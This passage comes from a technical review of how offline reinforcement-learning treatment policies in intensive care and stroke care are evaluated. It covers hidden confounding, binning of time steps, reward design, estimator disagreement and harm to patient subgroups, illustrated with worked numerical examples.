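Withholding the drug looks better only while Γ is below about 1.8, where the two ranges begin to overlap. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the *design sensitivity*. The true survival rates, 75% and 67.5%, lie outside the ranges for Γ = 2 and inside those for Γ = 3. At Γ = 16, the ranges are sure to include the true rates (apart from sampling error), but they are too wide to help anyone choose. Analysts can't determine the right Γ from the data, so they have to ask doctors how strongly unrecorded information affects their choices.

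With several decisions, the ranges can become too wide to be useful even for a small Γ. The simplest bound allows the weight for each decision to be wrong by a factor of Γ, and these errors multiply. With Γ = 1.1, the total weight over all 14 decisions could be wrong by a factor of $1.1^{14}$, or about 3.8. An estimated survival rate of 80% would then be compatible with anything from 21% to 100%. With Γ = 2, the factor would be 16,384.

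Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where hidden information affects a single, known decision. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics for sepsis, which doctors may delay because undiagnosed heart failure makes the infection harder to recognise. They assume that later treatment follows protocols that use recorded vital signs and laboratory results. To get a tighter lower bound, they fit a regression in which an outcome below the prediction counts Γ times as much as one above it. This lowers the predictions, which the method uses only for the share of patients who did not get the treatment.

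They tested this on simulated sepsis patients, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was better. The simulated doctors' first choice depended on a hidden factor with a Γ of 5. The simple bounds could no longer separate the policies once Γ reached 1.75, but the tighter ones could until it reached 5.6. With the tighter bounds, an analyst who allowed for the actual strength of hidden confounding would still have reached the correct conclusion.

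This result is useful for a decision made once, on arrival, but much less so for fluids and vasopressors, where doctors reassess the patient every few hours and may act on unrecorded signs each time. Namkoong and colleagues also found that poor overlap made estimation difficult beyond ten decisions, regardless of confounding.

Kallus and Zhou's *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with treatment that continues indefinitely. It weights each state by how much more or less often patients would be in it under the new policy, which avoids multiplying weights over many decisions. The bounds cover every value the new policy could have, given the data and the assumed limit on confounding. Kallus and Zhou demonstrated the method on a grid navigation task, so it is unclear how wide the bounds would be for hospital patients.

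### Comparing patients whose care matched the policy

*Concordance analysis* compares patients whose care happened to match a policy with patients whose care did not. Komorowski and colleagues used it to report that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched those the AI Clinician recommended, and researchers studying when to start vasopressin in septic shock have reported a similar association. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* found that patients waking from general anaesthesia had worse outcomes the more clinicians' ventilation differed from the algorithm's.

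A recent example is VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU described it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. They trained it by offline reinforcement learning on data from 3,002 adults, taking account of intensive care doctors' preferences, and tested it on the records of 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) explains that, after weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first four weeks that a patient is alive and breathing without a machine.

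Such a difference can arise even if following the recommendations has no effect on outcomes. Suppose that 100 stable patients average 22 ventilator-free days and 100 unstable patients average 10, whatever the ventilator settings. Doctors' choices match the algorithm's for 70 of the stable patients but only 30 of the unstable ones, who get unusual settings more often. The patients whose treatment matched then average 18.4 days and the others 13.6, a difference of 4.8 days. Weighting can remove this difference if the records show who was unstable. If doctors judged stability partly from something that wasn't recorded, some of the difference will remain.

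Timing can also bias the comparison. As in the sepsis records, patients with short stays, such as those who recover quickly, are more likely to match at every decision. If each decision has a 90% chance of matching, the chance that all of them match is 53% for six decisions but only 1.5% for 40. Measuring the share of decisions that match reduces this problem, but short stays will still be more common among patients with perfect agreement. Disagreement can also result from a patient's deterioration instead of causing it, because a doctor who sees a patient getting worse may abandon the usual settings. Errors in the recorded times can make the order of events even harder to establish.

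The VentPilot team also ran fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured the system over the clinicians. Nonalgorithmic stresses that this result is measured on the scale of the study's reward and is not the source of the 5.0 days. Fitted Q-evaluation does not protect against hidden severity, because both analyses use the same records. The second hospital makes it less likely that the association is peculiar to Seoul, but doctors at both hospitals could have departed from VentPilot's settings for the same kinds of patient. Repeating the comparison with random recommendations, as Gottesman and colleagues did for sepsis, would be a useful check. Even a convincing association would not show what happens when doctors see the advice, and the VentPilot team calls for clinical studies of the system's safety, usability and impact.

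### The Korean stroke registry

Rhee examined how easily a standard analysis can mistake differences in severity for a benefit of treatment. The main analysis used data from a registry of 20 Korean hospitals, covering 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main outcome was the score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard reward was minus one-sixth of this score, with a further penalty for death and a small bonus for little or no disability.

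The study used five families of algorithm: conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning, a decision transformer (a network that treats choosing treatments as predicting a sequence), and imitation of doctors. In a first comparison, where every algorithm had the same reward, none showed a reliable improvement over doctors. Rhee also designed 14 rewards but did not test every algorithm with every reward. The main results come from one version of conservative Q-learning.

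With the standard reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated this policy's value at 0.0069 above the doctors' (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014). Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for patients who worsened markedly within 72 hours, and the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That gain is equivalent to only 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, although many readers would take the result as strong evidence.

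The next step was to adjust the reward for *baseline prognosis*. A model predicted each patient's disability score from 743 characteristics that excluded treatment, and explained 70% of the variation. The adjusted reward used the difference between the actual and predicted scores, so a patient did not count against a treatment merely for having arrived with a severe stroke. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way. The estimated gains were:

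| Penalty for early worsening | Unadjusted disability score | Adjusted disability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Unadjusted | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Adjusted | not reported | +0.0025 |

Rhee describes a two-by-two experiment in which the score and the penalty are each either adjusted or unadjusted. That description corresponds to the lower two rows, but the published average effect of adjusting the score, −0.0101, matches the upper two. Adjusting the score reduced the gain either way. With the unadjusted penalty, it turned an apparent improvement into an apparent loss. With both adjustments, the gain was 0.0025 (interval −0.0024 to 0.0075).

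Rhee attributes 218.6% of the fall in the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 to the disability score. The figure exceeds 100% because adjusting the score lowered the gain by 0.0167, and adjusting the penalty then raised it by 0.0090. The second change could easily be due to chance, so the percentage is less precise than it looks.

When the outcome was disability after one year, adjustment also reduced the gain, from 0.0133 to −0.0004 among 35,744 patients. This suggests that the result does not depend on using the three-month outcome, but the patients largely overlap with those in the main analysis.

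### Why subtracting prognosis changed the result

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as how well treatment worked. Yet in principle, subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's starting condition should not change the comparison between two policies. If $g(s_1)$ is the amount subtracted and $G$ is the return, then

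$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[G-g(s_1)\bigr]=V^\pi-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(s_1)\bigr]$$

Both policies start with the same patients, so both lose the same amount and the difference between them stays the same.

Adjusting outcomes for prognosis can change the result if the evaluation has not fully accounted for severity. In the vasopressor example, survival is 12 points lower with the drug when severity is ignored. Among treated and untreated patients combined, survival was 86% in the less ill and 58% in the severely ill. After we subtract these rates from the patients' outcomes, the treated patients do 4.8 points better than the untreated ones, so the drug appears to help. In the stroke study, the prognosis model used 743 characteristics and the policy's state only 421, so the adjustment may have supplied information that the evaluation lacked.

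Two other changes could have contributed. The adjusted reward left out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for little disability. The algorithm also learned a new policy from the adjusted reward, so the two scores are for different policies. The experiment is good evidence that the gain was fragile, but it does not show how much of the gain came from confounding.

### Why a high E-value missed the problem

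Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the *E-value* in 2017 as a simple measure of how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain away a result. If RR is the ratio between the risks in two groups, with the larger risk on top, then

$$E=\mathrm{RR}+\sqrt{\mathrm{RR}\,(\mathrm{RR}-1)}$$

For example, if one treatment appears to double the risk of death, E is about 3.4. To explain the whole result, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both the treatment and death, or a weaker association with one and a stronger association with the other.

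The stroke policy's gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out any plausible confounder. Rhee argues that this figure was misleading because an E-value concerns factors missing from the data, whereas stroke severity was in the data and affected the result through the reward. The warning is fair because an E-value rests on the assumption that the analysis handled all the measured factors properly.

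The calculation was also at fault. A gain in policy value is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it with

$$\mathrm{RR}=\exp\left(\frac{|\text{gain}|}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

and acknowledged that this was not a standard method. The fraction measures how clearly the gain differs from zero, which is a different matter from how large it is. Here it gives a risk ratio of about 9.4. If the standard error halved and the gain stayed the same, the E-value would jump to about 178, although a confounder would need to be no stronger than before to produce the gain. Other ways of calculating the standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302 for the same result.

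The usual way to convert an effect on a continuous outcome to a risk ratio is to divide it by the outcome's standard deviation, multiply by 0.91 and take the exponential. If we treat the whole gain as 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, which had a standard deviation of 1.7, the risk ratio is about 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2. A very weak hidden factor could therefore explain the gain, and a conventional E-value would have shown this.

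### Did the adjustment remove a real benefit?

Subtracting prognosis can also remove part of a treatment's true effect. In the vasopressor example, it left a benefit of 4.8 points when the true average was 7.5. The predicted survival of the severely ill already included the drug's benefit, because most of them had received it. If $e(X)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $X$ receives the treatment, and the benefit is the same for everyone, the share that survives the adjustment is

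$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e(X)\,(1-e(X))\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. For the vasopressor this is 0.16/0.25, or 64%. The more closely treatment follows the patient's condition, the more of its effect the adjustment removes.

Rhee applied this formula to statins and found that the adjustment would remove about 27% of their effect. In a second test, Rhee added known benefits to simulated outcomes, and the adjustment removed 24–26% of them. Allowing for a 27% loss raises the gain of 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still well below the original 0.0069. The adjustment is therefore unlikely to have removed a large benefit of the kind tested. However, the tests covered only statins, while the policy chose among six drug combinations. The tests also assumed the same benefit for every patient, although the registry contained hints that effects might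 differ with stroke severity.

The remaining uncertainty is also wider than Rhee's word for the result, "null", might suggest. The upper end of the interval for the fully adjusted gain is 0.0075, or 0.0103 after allowing for a 27% loss, so the data do not rule out a benefit about as large as the original 0.0101. Rhee considers a benefit of that size too small to matter, because the smallest difference patients would notice is a whole point on the disability scale. But an average gain of 0.06 points could mean that six patients in every 100 improve by a whole point, which would be worth a change of prescription. Rhee accepts that smaller effects could matter across a population and that detecting them reliably would take a randomised trial.

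A separate analysis without reinforcement learning compared patients who received statins with those who did not. The estimated benefit fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088 after adjustment, and to 0.0029 among the 9,900 patients who had a realistic chance of either choice. This suggests that severity inflated the original results, but the analysis would share any errors in the prognosis model, which it also uses. It also evaluates only statins, which 90% of the patients received, rather than the learned policy.

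The study provides little evidence about long courses of treatment. Of the 421 characteristics in the state, 414 were almost identical at both decisions, so the problem was close to a single choice.

Missing outcomes are another weakness. About 4,900 otherwise eligible patients had no disability score at three months, and their strokes had been more severe on average. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) show that if the chance of recording an outcome depends on the outcome, estimates can be biased even among patients with the same state and treatment. Suppose 80 of 100 patients on a drug do well and 20 do badly, but half of those who do badly miss their follow-up. The recorded success rate would then be 80 in 90, or 89%, instead of 80%. Wei and colleagues propose inferring missing rewards from the patient's next recorded state. For the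 stroke patients, that would require a later observation, such as a disability score at one year, but patients without that score also tended to have had more severe strokes.

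## How the handling of time and outcomes changes the answer

Hospital staff may take a patient's blood pressure every few minutes in a crisis and every few hours on a quiet night, but most reinforcement learning algorithms take one state and one action at regular steps. Researchers therefore use *temporal resampling*, which divides each record into windows of equal length, called bins, and reduces the data in each bin to one set of numbers. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data. Of the other seven, only one modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

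### One dose in a four-hour bin

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure averages 75 mmHg from 04:00 to 08:00. At 09:00 it is 55, and at 09:10 a doctor starts norepinephrine. The pressure is 70 at 10:00 and 73 at 11:00, and it averages 74 from 12:00 to 16:00. The drop, the decision to treat and the recovery all fall in the four-hour bin from 08:00 to 12:00, where the pressure averages 66.

| Where the state comes from | Pressure before the dose | Pressure after the dose | Apparent effect |
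|---|---|---|---|
| Same bin as the dose | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| Bin before the dose | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Last reading before the dose | 55 | 70 | +15 |

When the state and the dose come from the same bin, the state includes two readings from after the decision. The patient's blood pressure appears to be above the usual target of 65, so the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to someone who did not need it. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) examines the effects of this *temporal misalignment* on reinforcement learning for sepsis. A misaligned policy also cannot work at the bedside as it did in testing, because the 11:00 reading is not available at 09:10.

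Misaligning the times of the state and the treatment can reverse a recommendation. Suppose that 200 patients have low blood pressure and doctors give half of them a vasopressor. The drug restores pressure in 60 patients, of whom 54 survive. It fails in the other 40, of whom 16 survive, so 70% of treated patients survive overall. The untreated patients' pressure stays low, and 60% of them survive. If the state uses readings from after the dose, the 60 patients who responded no longer count as having low pressure. The analyst then compares the other 40 treated patients, of whom 40% survive, with the untreated patients, of whom 60% survive. The drug appears to lower survival by 20 percentage points when it actually raises survival by 10, and the algorithm learns to withhold it from patients with low pressure.

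The state can also mistakenly include the dose itself. When Luo and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician's task, they removed the four-hour fluid total from the state because it was part of the action.

The recommended remedy is to take the state from the bin before the dose. This keeps later information out, but Frost and colleagues point out that it can reverse cause and effect. In the example, the fall in pressure that prompted the dose appears to be a result of it.

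### Insulin in real and simulated patients

To find out how often this happens, Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. They looked for glucose readings above 10 mmol/L followed by a higher insulin rate, and readings below 3.9 mmol/L followed by a lower rate or a stopped infusion. They found about 41,000 such pairs. Binning reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of them, and wider bins reversed a larger share.

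The figure is so high because the doctors reacted quickly, with a median response time to high glucose of 14 minutes. If bins start at arbitrary times, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin. Averaging also hid dangerous readings. For example, glucose readings of 3.0 and 9.0 mmol/L average to a normal 6.0, although the 3.0 needs prompt treatment.

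To measure the effect on learned policies, the researchers used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They changed it so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A partly trained algorithm stood in for the doctor and generated 10 million steps of data. The researchers then trained three algorithms (imitation of the doctor, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning) on the data with their original timing and on versions resampled to intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. They tested every policy on six virtual patients held out of training.

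With the original timing, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour bins, every policy did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. No policy outperformed the doctor with two-hour bins either. Ten-minute bins avoided false averages but split a two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions. With these bins, only implicit Q-learning outperformed the doctor, and it did so modestly.

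Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on the original and 10-minute data, but on the binned data it predicted 1.5 to 3 times the returns the policies achieved. The evaluation model was trained on the same distorted records as the policies, so it made the same errors about insulin's effects.

The policies trained on the original timing used a *semi-Markov decision process*, which allows the time between decisions to vary. If $\Delta$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the discounted reward collected in between, the learning target becomes

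$$y=r+\gamma^{\Delta}V(s')$$

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per 10 minutes, the value of the next state counts for 99% when the next decision comes after 10 minutes and 89% when it comes after two hours. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argued for discounting by elapsed time in this way, but few healthcare studies do so.

The 60% loss may not carry over to hospitals. In the simulator, the timing of decisions did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The four-hour policies were also never tested on a four-hour schedule, so part of the loss may come from using them at the wrong intervals. The failure of fitted Q-evaluation is harder to dismiss, because 45 of the 50 studies in the review used only historical data for evaluation.

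### Longer and shorter steps for sepsis

Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, ten used only four-hour steps, as the AI Clinician had. In that 2025 study, Yingchuan Sun and Shengpu Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from the Boston database. They took each state from the window before the dose and trained policies by batch-constrained Q-learning. One set of policies used a model of the doctors based on similar past cases, and the other used a neural network.

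To make the comparison fair, they converted each policy's doses so that they could test it on data with any of the four step lengths. Survival scored 100 and death 0, which put the doctors at 94.1. These are the weighted importance sampling results on one-hour data:

| Step length in training | Value, similar cases | Effective sample size | Value, neural network | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
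| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 95.7 | 160 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 93.8 | 68 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 90.6 | 30 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 96.4 | 16 |

The four-hour policy ranked first under one model of the doctors and last under the other, and the eight-hour policy did the opposite. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the four-hour neural network policy a score of 96.4, the highest in its group. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies based on similar cases were the most stable across all their tests. The evidence is weak, because the effective sample sizes are small for a test set of about 2,760 stays and many of the intervals overlap. Sun and Tang also chose the minimum effective sample sizes by hand.

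Step length also affects how reliable an evaluation appears. For the policies based on similar cases, the effective sample size was at most 50 on one-hour data but more than 300 on eight-hour data. A 40-hour stay contains 40 one-hour decisions but only five eight-hour ones, so doctors have fewer chances to depart from the policy when steps are longer. Merging eight hours into one decision hides any disagreements between doctors and the policy within those hours, so the larger effective sample size does not mean the records contain more information about hourly care.

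### Rankings that depend on the reward and the estimator

Luo and colleagues tested ten policies on nine measures, 13 groups of patients and three rewards. They ran each of the 3,510 combinations five times, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The policies included four reinforcement learning algorithms, a model that imitated doctors, and simple rules such as giving random doses or no drugs.

One reward scored only survival. Another subtracted the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a summary of abnormal vital signs, at every step, with a further penalty for death. The third combined survival with changes in SOFA, a score for organ failure, and in lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. A one-point rise in SOFA lowers this third reward by 0.125, while a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate lowers it by about 1.5, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. Such weights reflect the designer's judgement,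 and the learned policy depends on them. Rhee's adjustment for baseline prognosis also changed the reward and altered the apparent benefit.

The deep Q-network ranked first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did with the survival reward. With the SOFA reward, the imitation model ranked first more often than any reinforcement learning algorithm. These counts also depend on which measures were used. Four of the nine measured similarity to doctors' choices, which favours imitation, and another four were versions of weighted importance sampling.

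With the NEWS2 reward, where scores closer to zero are better, the doctors' actual average was −4.39. The estimates for eight of the ten policies were:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
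| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Weighted importance sampling scored random doses above the doctors and every learned policy except the deep Q-network. The doubly robust method ranked giving everyone maximum doses second among the ten policies. It also scored every policy far above the doctors, including the one that gave no drugs, so its estimates must be badly wrong. Batch-constrained Q-learning and giving no drugs had the same weighted importance sampling score to two decimal places, probably because the same few patients had most of the weight in both estimates.

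Calibrating the model of the doctors' decisions better did not solve the problem. Adjusting its probabilities made the largest importance weights even larger, and some simple rules still scored higher than the doctors. Luo and colleagues found groups of patients, such as those whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, in which conservative Q-learning outperformed imitation on nearly all measures. However, they defined these groups by how NEWS2 changed during the stay, so a doctor choosing the first dose could not know which group a patient would belong to. The treatment itself may also have affected which group that was.

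Researchers have since addressed some of these problems. *EpiCare* (2024) provides a common set of simulated treatment tasks and uses it to test five offline algorithms and five evaluation methods. Lee and colleagues selected the settings for their loop-diuretic study across ten data splits, but they note that the field still has no standard way to choose settings.

### What a shared dataset must keep

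Some of the damage from binning is permanent if the people who share a dataset release only the binned version. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which details matter when a policy makes a single decision. With one decision, the importance weight is the single ratio $w(h,a)=\pi(a\mid h)/b(a\mid h)$, where $h$ is the patient's full history. A release may merge two histories into one record without harming the evaluation only if they have the same weight for every treatment. Otherwise, different values of the policy can fit the released data equally well, however many patients there are. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the greatest possible width of this range for one released record is

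$$\Omega=\inf_{c}\ \sup_{h}\ \sum_a b(a\mid h)\,\bigl|w(h,a)-c_a\bigr|$$

where $h$ runs over the merged histories and $c$ is a single set of weights chosen to fit all of them as closely as possible.

For example, suppose an app sends walking suggestions 30% of the time, and an analyst wants to evaluate a rule that sends them only to people who have taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. For people below the threshold, the weights are 3.33 for a suggestion and 0 for none. For people above it, they are 0 and 1.43. If the released data merge the two groups, the best compromise weights are 1.67 for a suggestion and 0.71 for none, and Ω is 1, the whole range of possible outcomes. Suppose people go for a walk half the time, whether or not they get a suggestion. The rule might send suggestions exactly when they help or exactly when they put people off, so its success rate could be anything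 from 0 to 100%. Also releasing whether each person was below 150 steps would remove this uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues tested this threshold on 6,590 decision times from the first HeartSteps study, whose public data include both minute-by-minute steps and a 40-minute total. They removed the total and grouped the steps into bins. With five-minute bins, there were 6.4–6.9% of cases, depending on where the bins started, in which they could not tell whether the person was below the threshold. With 30-minute bins, the figure was 33–51%. Restoring the total resolved every case. Even with minute-level data, counting back from the exact timestamp instead of the start of the minute changed whether the person was below the threshold in 1.3% of cases.

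Evaluating a sepsis policy that starts a vasopressor when blood pressure falls below 65 requires the last reading before each decision, not a four-hour average. Hospitals cannot know which policies researchers will later want to test, so they should keep the original times of measurements and doses wherever privacy allows. They should also keep the treatment probabilities if an algorithm chose the doses.

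### Checks on a published result

A paper should report which readings make up each state and when the dose began or changed. The state should include no reading taken after that moment and no total that contains the new dose. If the state comes from the previous bin, the reader also needs to know how quickly doctors usually react, because a four-hour gap matters much less for a drug that doctors review once a day than for insulin.

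Researchers should repeat the analysis with at least one shorter time step and test both policies on the same patients and the same version of the data. If the recommended doses change greatly, the study has not established which policy to use. Researchers should also report results for random doses, no treatment, the most common treatment and a model that imitates doctors. If random doses score higher than the doctors' decisions, the evaluation has probably failed, and the learned policy's score from the same evaluation is no more reliable.

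With three rewards, four step lengths and five estimators, researchers can analyse the same records in 60 ways. If the policy had no benefit and each analysis independently had a 5% chance of showing one, the chance that at least one would falsely show a benefit would be 95%. Real analyses share patients, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Researchers can guard against this by publishing their choice of patients, step length, reward, estimator and minimum effective sample size before they open the test data. Setting aside a later year of admissions for testing, as the loop-diuretic study did, gives some protection, but researchers can still choose the most favourable estimator after seeing the results.

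## How differences between patients complicate evaluation

The value of a policy is an average over patients, so a policy with a high value can still harm some of them. Suppose a new policy raises survival by 2 percentage points for 80% of patients and lowers it by 6 points for the other 20%. Among 1,000 patients, it prevents 16 deaths in the larger group and causes 12 in the smaller one. The average gain is 0.4 points, and even an exact estimate of it would not show that a fifth of the patients were worse off. If doctors could tell the two groups apart and used the policy only for the 80%, the average gain across all patients would be 1.6 points.

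Finding a group that a policy harms takes much more data than estimating the policy's average outcome. If the effective sample size is 50, a group with a tenth of the weighted information has about 5 effective patients. If 20% of patients die, the standard error of that group's death rate is 18 percentage points, compared with 6 for the whole sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point increase in a group's death rate, researchers would need about 350 effective patients in the group, even if they knew its death rate under the doctors' treatment exactly. If the group makes up a fifth of patients, they would need about 1,750 effective patients overall. The loop-diuretic study had enough, but many sepsis evaluations had an effective sample size below 100.

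### Four kinds of difference

*Baseline risk* is a patient's chance of a bad outcome, apart from any effect of treatment. If the state includes it, an algorithm can compare patients who were equally ill. If not, the algorithm may attribute the deaths of sicker patients to the drug they received. Baseline risk also affects evaluation, because a policy can score well when the few patients with most of the weight in the estimate were never very ill. The absolute benefit of a treatment depends on baseline risk too. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a tenth saves eight lives per 200 patients whose risk is 40%, but one per 200 patients whose risk is 5%.

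Patients also respond differently to the same treatment, a variation statisticians call treatment-effect heterogeneity. An algorithm can treat two groups differently only if its states distinguish them. When one of the AI Clinician's 750 states mixed patients who needed fluid with patients whom fluid would harm, the algorithm had to choose the same dose for both groups, based on the average result. An evaluation of that policy could estimate its average value correctly without revealing the harm to the second group.

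A third possibility is a *condition hidden from the record*, such as undiagnosed heart failure, which makes large volumes of fluid dangerous. If doctors notice the condition and act on it without recording it, the data are confounded. If nobody notices it, importance weights can still give the right average, but no analysis of recorded subgroups will directly identify the patients at risk. Fitted Q-evaluation may still be wrong in that case, because it assumes the Markov property, which fails when a patient's earlier reactions contain information missing from the current state. *OPERA* (2024), which combines several evaluation methods, recreates this problem in a sepsis simulator. A fifth of the simulated patients have diabetes, and in one version the policy sees neither the diagnosis nor the glucose level.

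Hospitals differ in *case mix* (the kinds of patients they admit) and in *practice* (the treatments their doctors prefer). Suppose two hospitals each treat 500 patients, and survival is 90% at the first and 60% at the second, with or without a certain drug. Doctors at the first hospital give the drug to 80% of patients, and doctors at the second give it to 20%. An analyst who ignores the hospital will think that doctors give the drug half the time, and so will weight every treated patient by 2. The estimated survival rate is then 84% if everyone gets the drug and 66% if nobody does, although the true rate is 75% either way. Including the hospital in the model of the doctors' choices corrects this error, but only if each hospital sometimes gives the drug and sometimes withholds it.

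### Estimating the gain in each group

The simplest check is to estimate the policy's value separately for groups that doctors consider important, such as patients with kidney disease. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) also uses such estimates to choose treatment. It divides past participants into groups by their starting state, estimates which candidate policy most improves on existing practice in each group, and assigns each new participant the policy chosen for their group.

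Separate estimates for small groups are very noisy. *Partial pooling* moves each one towards the overall result, and moves the noisiest ones furthest. If $\hat D_g$ is the estimated gain over doctors in group $g$ and $\hat D$ is the overall gain, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde D_g=k_g\hat D_g+(1-k_g)\hat D,\qquad k_g=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the group's estimate and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the true gains across groups. Suppose $\sigma_0$ is 4 percentage points and the overall gain is 0.4. A group with 5 effective patients and an estimated loss of 20 points has a $k_g$ of only 0.05, so its pooled estimate is a loss of 0.6. A group with 500 effective patients and an estimated loss of 6 points has a $k_g$ of 0.83, and its pooled estimate is still a loss of 4.9.

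Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, researchers had no reason to expect one group to differ from the rest. If doctors already know that patients with kidney failure clear a drug slowly, moving that group's estimate towards the average could hide a real danger. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* uses a related method that shares information between similar cases. This reduces noise in the estimates but introduces bias if cases in the same cluster respond differently.

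### Letting the data choose the groups

Doctors may not know in advance which patients a policy would harm. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, developed an algorithm that searches for such groups. For a group $\ell$ with $N_\ell$ patients, it estimates the gain over doctors as

$$\hat D_\ell=\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{i\in\ell}(w_i-1)\,G_i$$

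where $w_i$ is the patient's importance weight and $G_i$ the return. The weighted return estimates what the new policy would achieve, and subtracting the unweighted return removes what the doctors achieved.

The algorithm builds a decision tree. It considers ways to split patients by what was known at the start, makes the split that most reduces a loss function, and stops when no split reduces it. The main part of the loss is

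$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\hat D_{\ell(i)}^2+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i}U_{\ell(i)},\qquad U_\ell=G_{\max}^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff},\ell}}-\frac{1}{N_\ell}\right)$$

where $\ell(i)$ is patient $i$'s group, $n_{\text{eff},\ell}$ is the group's effective sample size and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The squared gains favour splits that separate patients who benefit from patients who are harmed. $U_\ell$ is an upper limit on the variance of the group's estimate, so it penalises groups that contain little information. A further penalty discourages groups whose estimated gain or loss, after an allowance for uncertainty, is smaller than a threshold that doctors can set.

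The policy that helps 80% of patients by 2 points and harms 20% by 6 illustrates how much data a split requires when survival is scored as 100 and death as 0. If the estimates match the true effects, separating the two groups raises the average squared gain from 0.16 to 10.4. It also doubles the average of $U$, because each group has only its share of the effective sample. Without the further penalty, and if the effective sample size is a small fraction of the number of patients, the split lowers the loss only when the whole sample's effective size is about 2,000 or more.

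Keramati and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50,000 simulated sepsis patients. The new policy used vasopressors less and ventilators more than the simulated doctors did. It was better on average but worse for some groups, including patients with diabetes, whom the algorithm reliably identified as a group. With 13 decisions per patient, a version that used the ordinary sample variance instead of the limit on the variance divided the patients into 26 groups on average, while the full method found four. The ordinary variance can be misleadingly small when the sample contains no patients with large weights. Even the full method became less accurate as the number of decisions grew.

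Keramati and colleagues also applied their method to sepsis records from the Boston database, with a policy they had designed to stay close to doctors' practice. The policy's estimated value was 65.33, a gain of 2.43, with an effective sample size of 147. The cohort's death rate of 18.4% suggests that survival scores 100 and death −100, in which case the gain equals about 1.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The algorithm divided the patients into five groups and estimated that two of them would gain nothing or be harmed. The researchers caution that noise affects both the choice of groups and the estimates of their gains. Their formula for $U$ allows a standard error of up to about 8 points for the whole cohort, so even the average gain may be due to chance.

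A second policy used vasopressors more often than doctors did. The three groups it was estimated to harm all had higher organ-failure scores, which an intensive care specialist found plausible. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had given more vasopressor to patients who looked worse for reasons missing from the records. Within every group, the method requires overlap and assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome.

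### The multiple-testing problem

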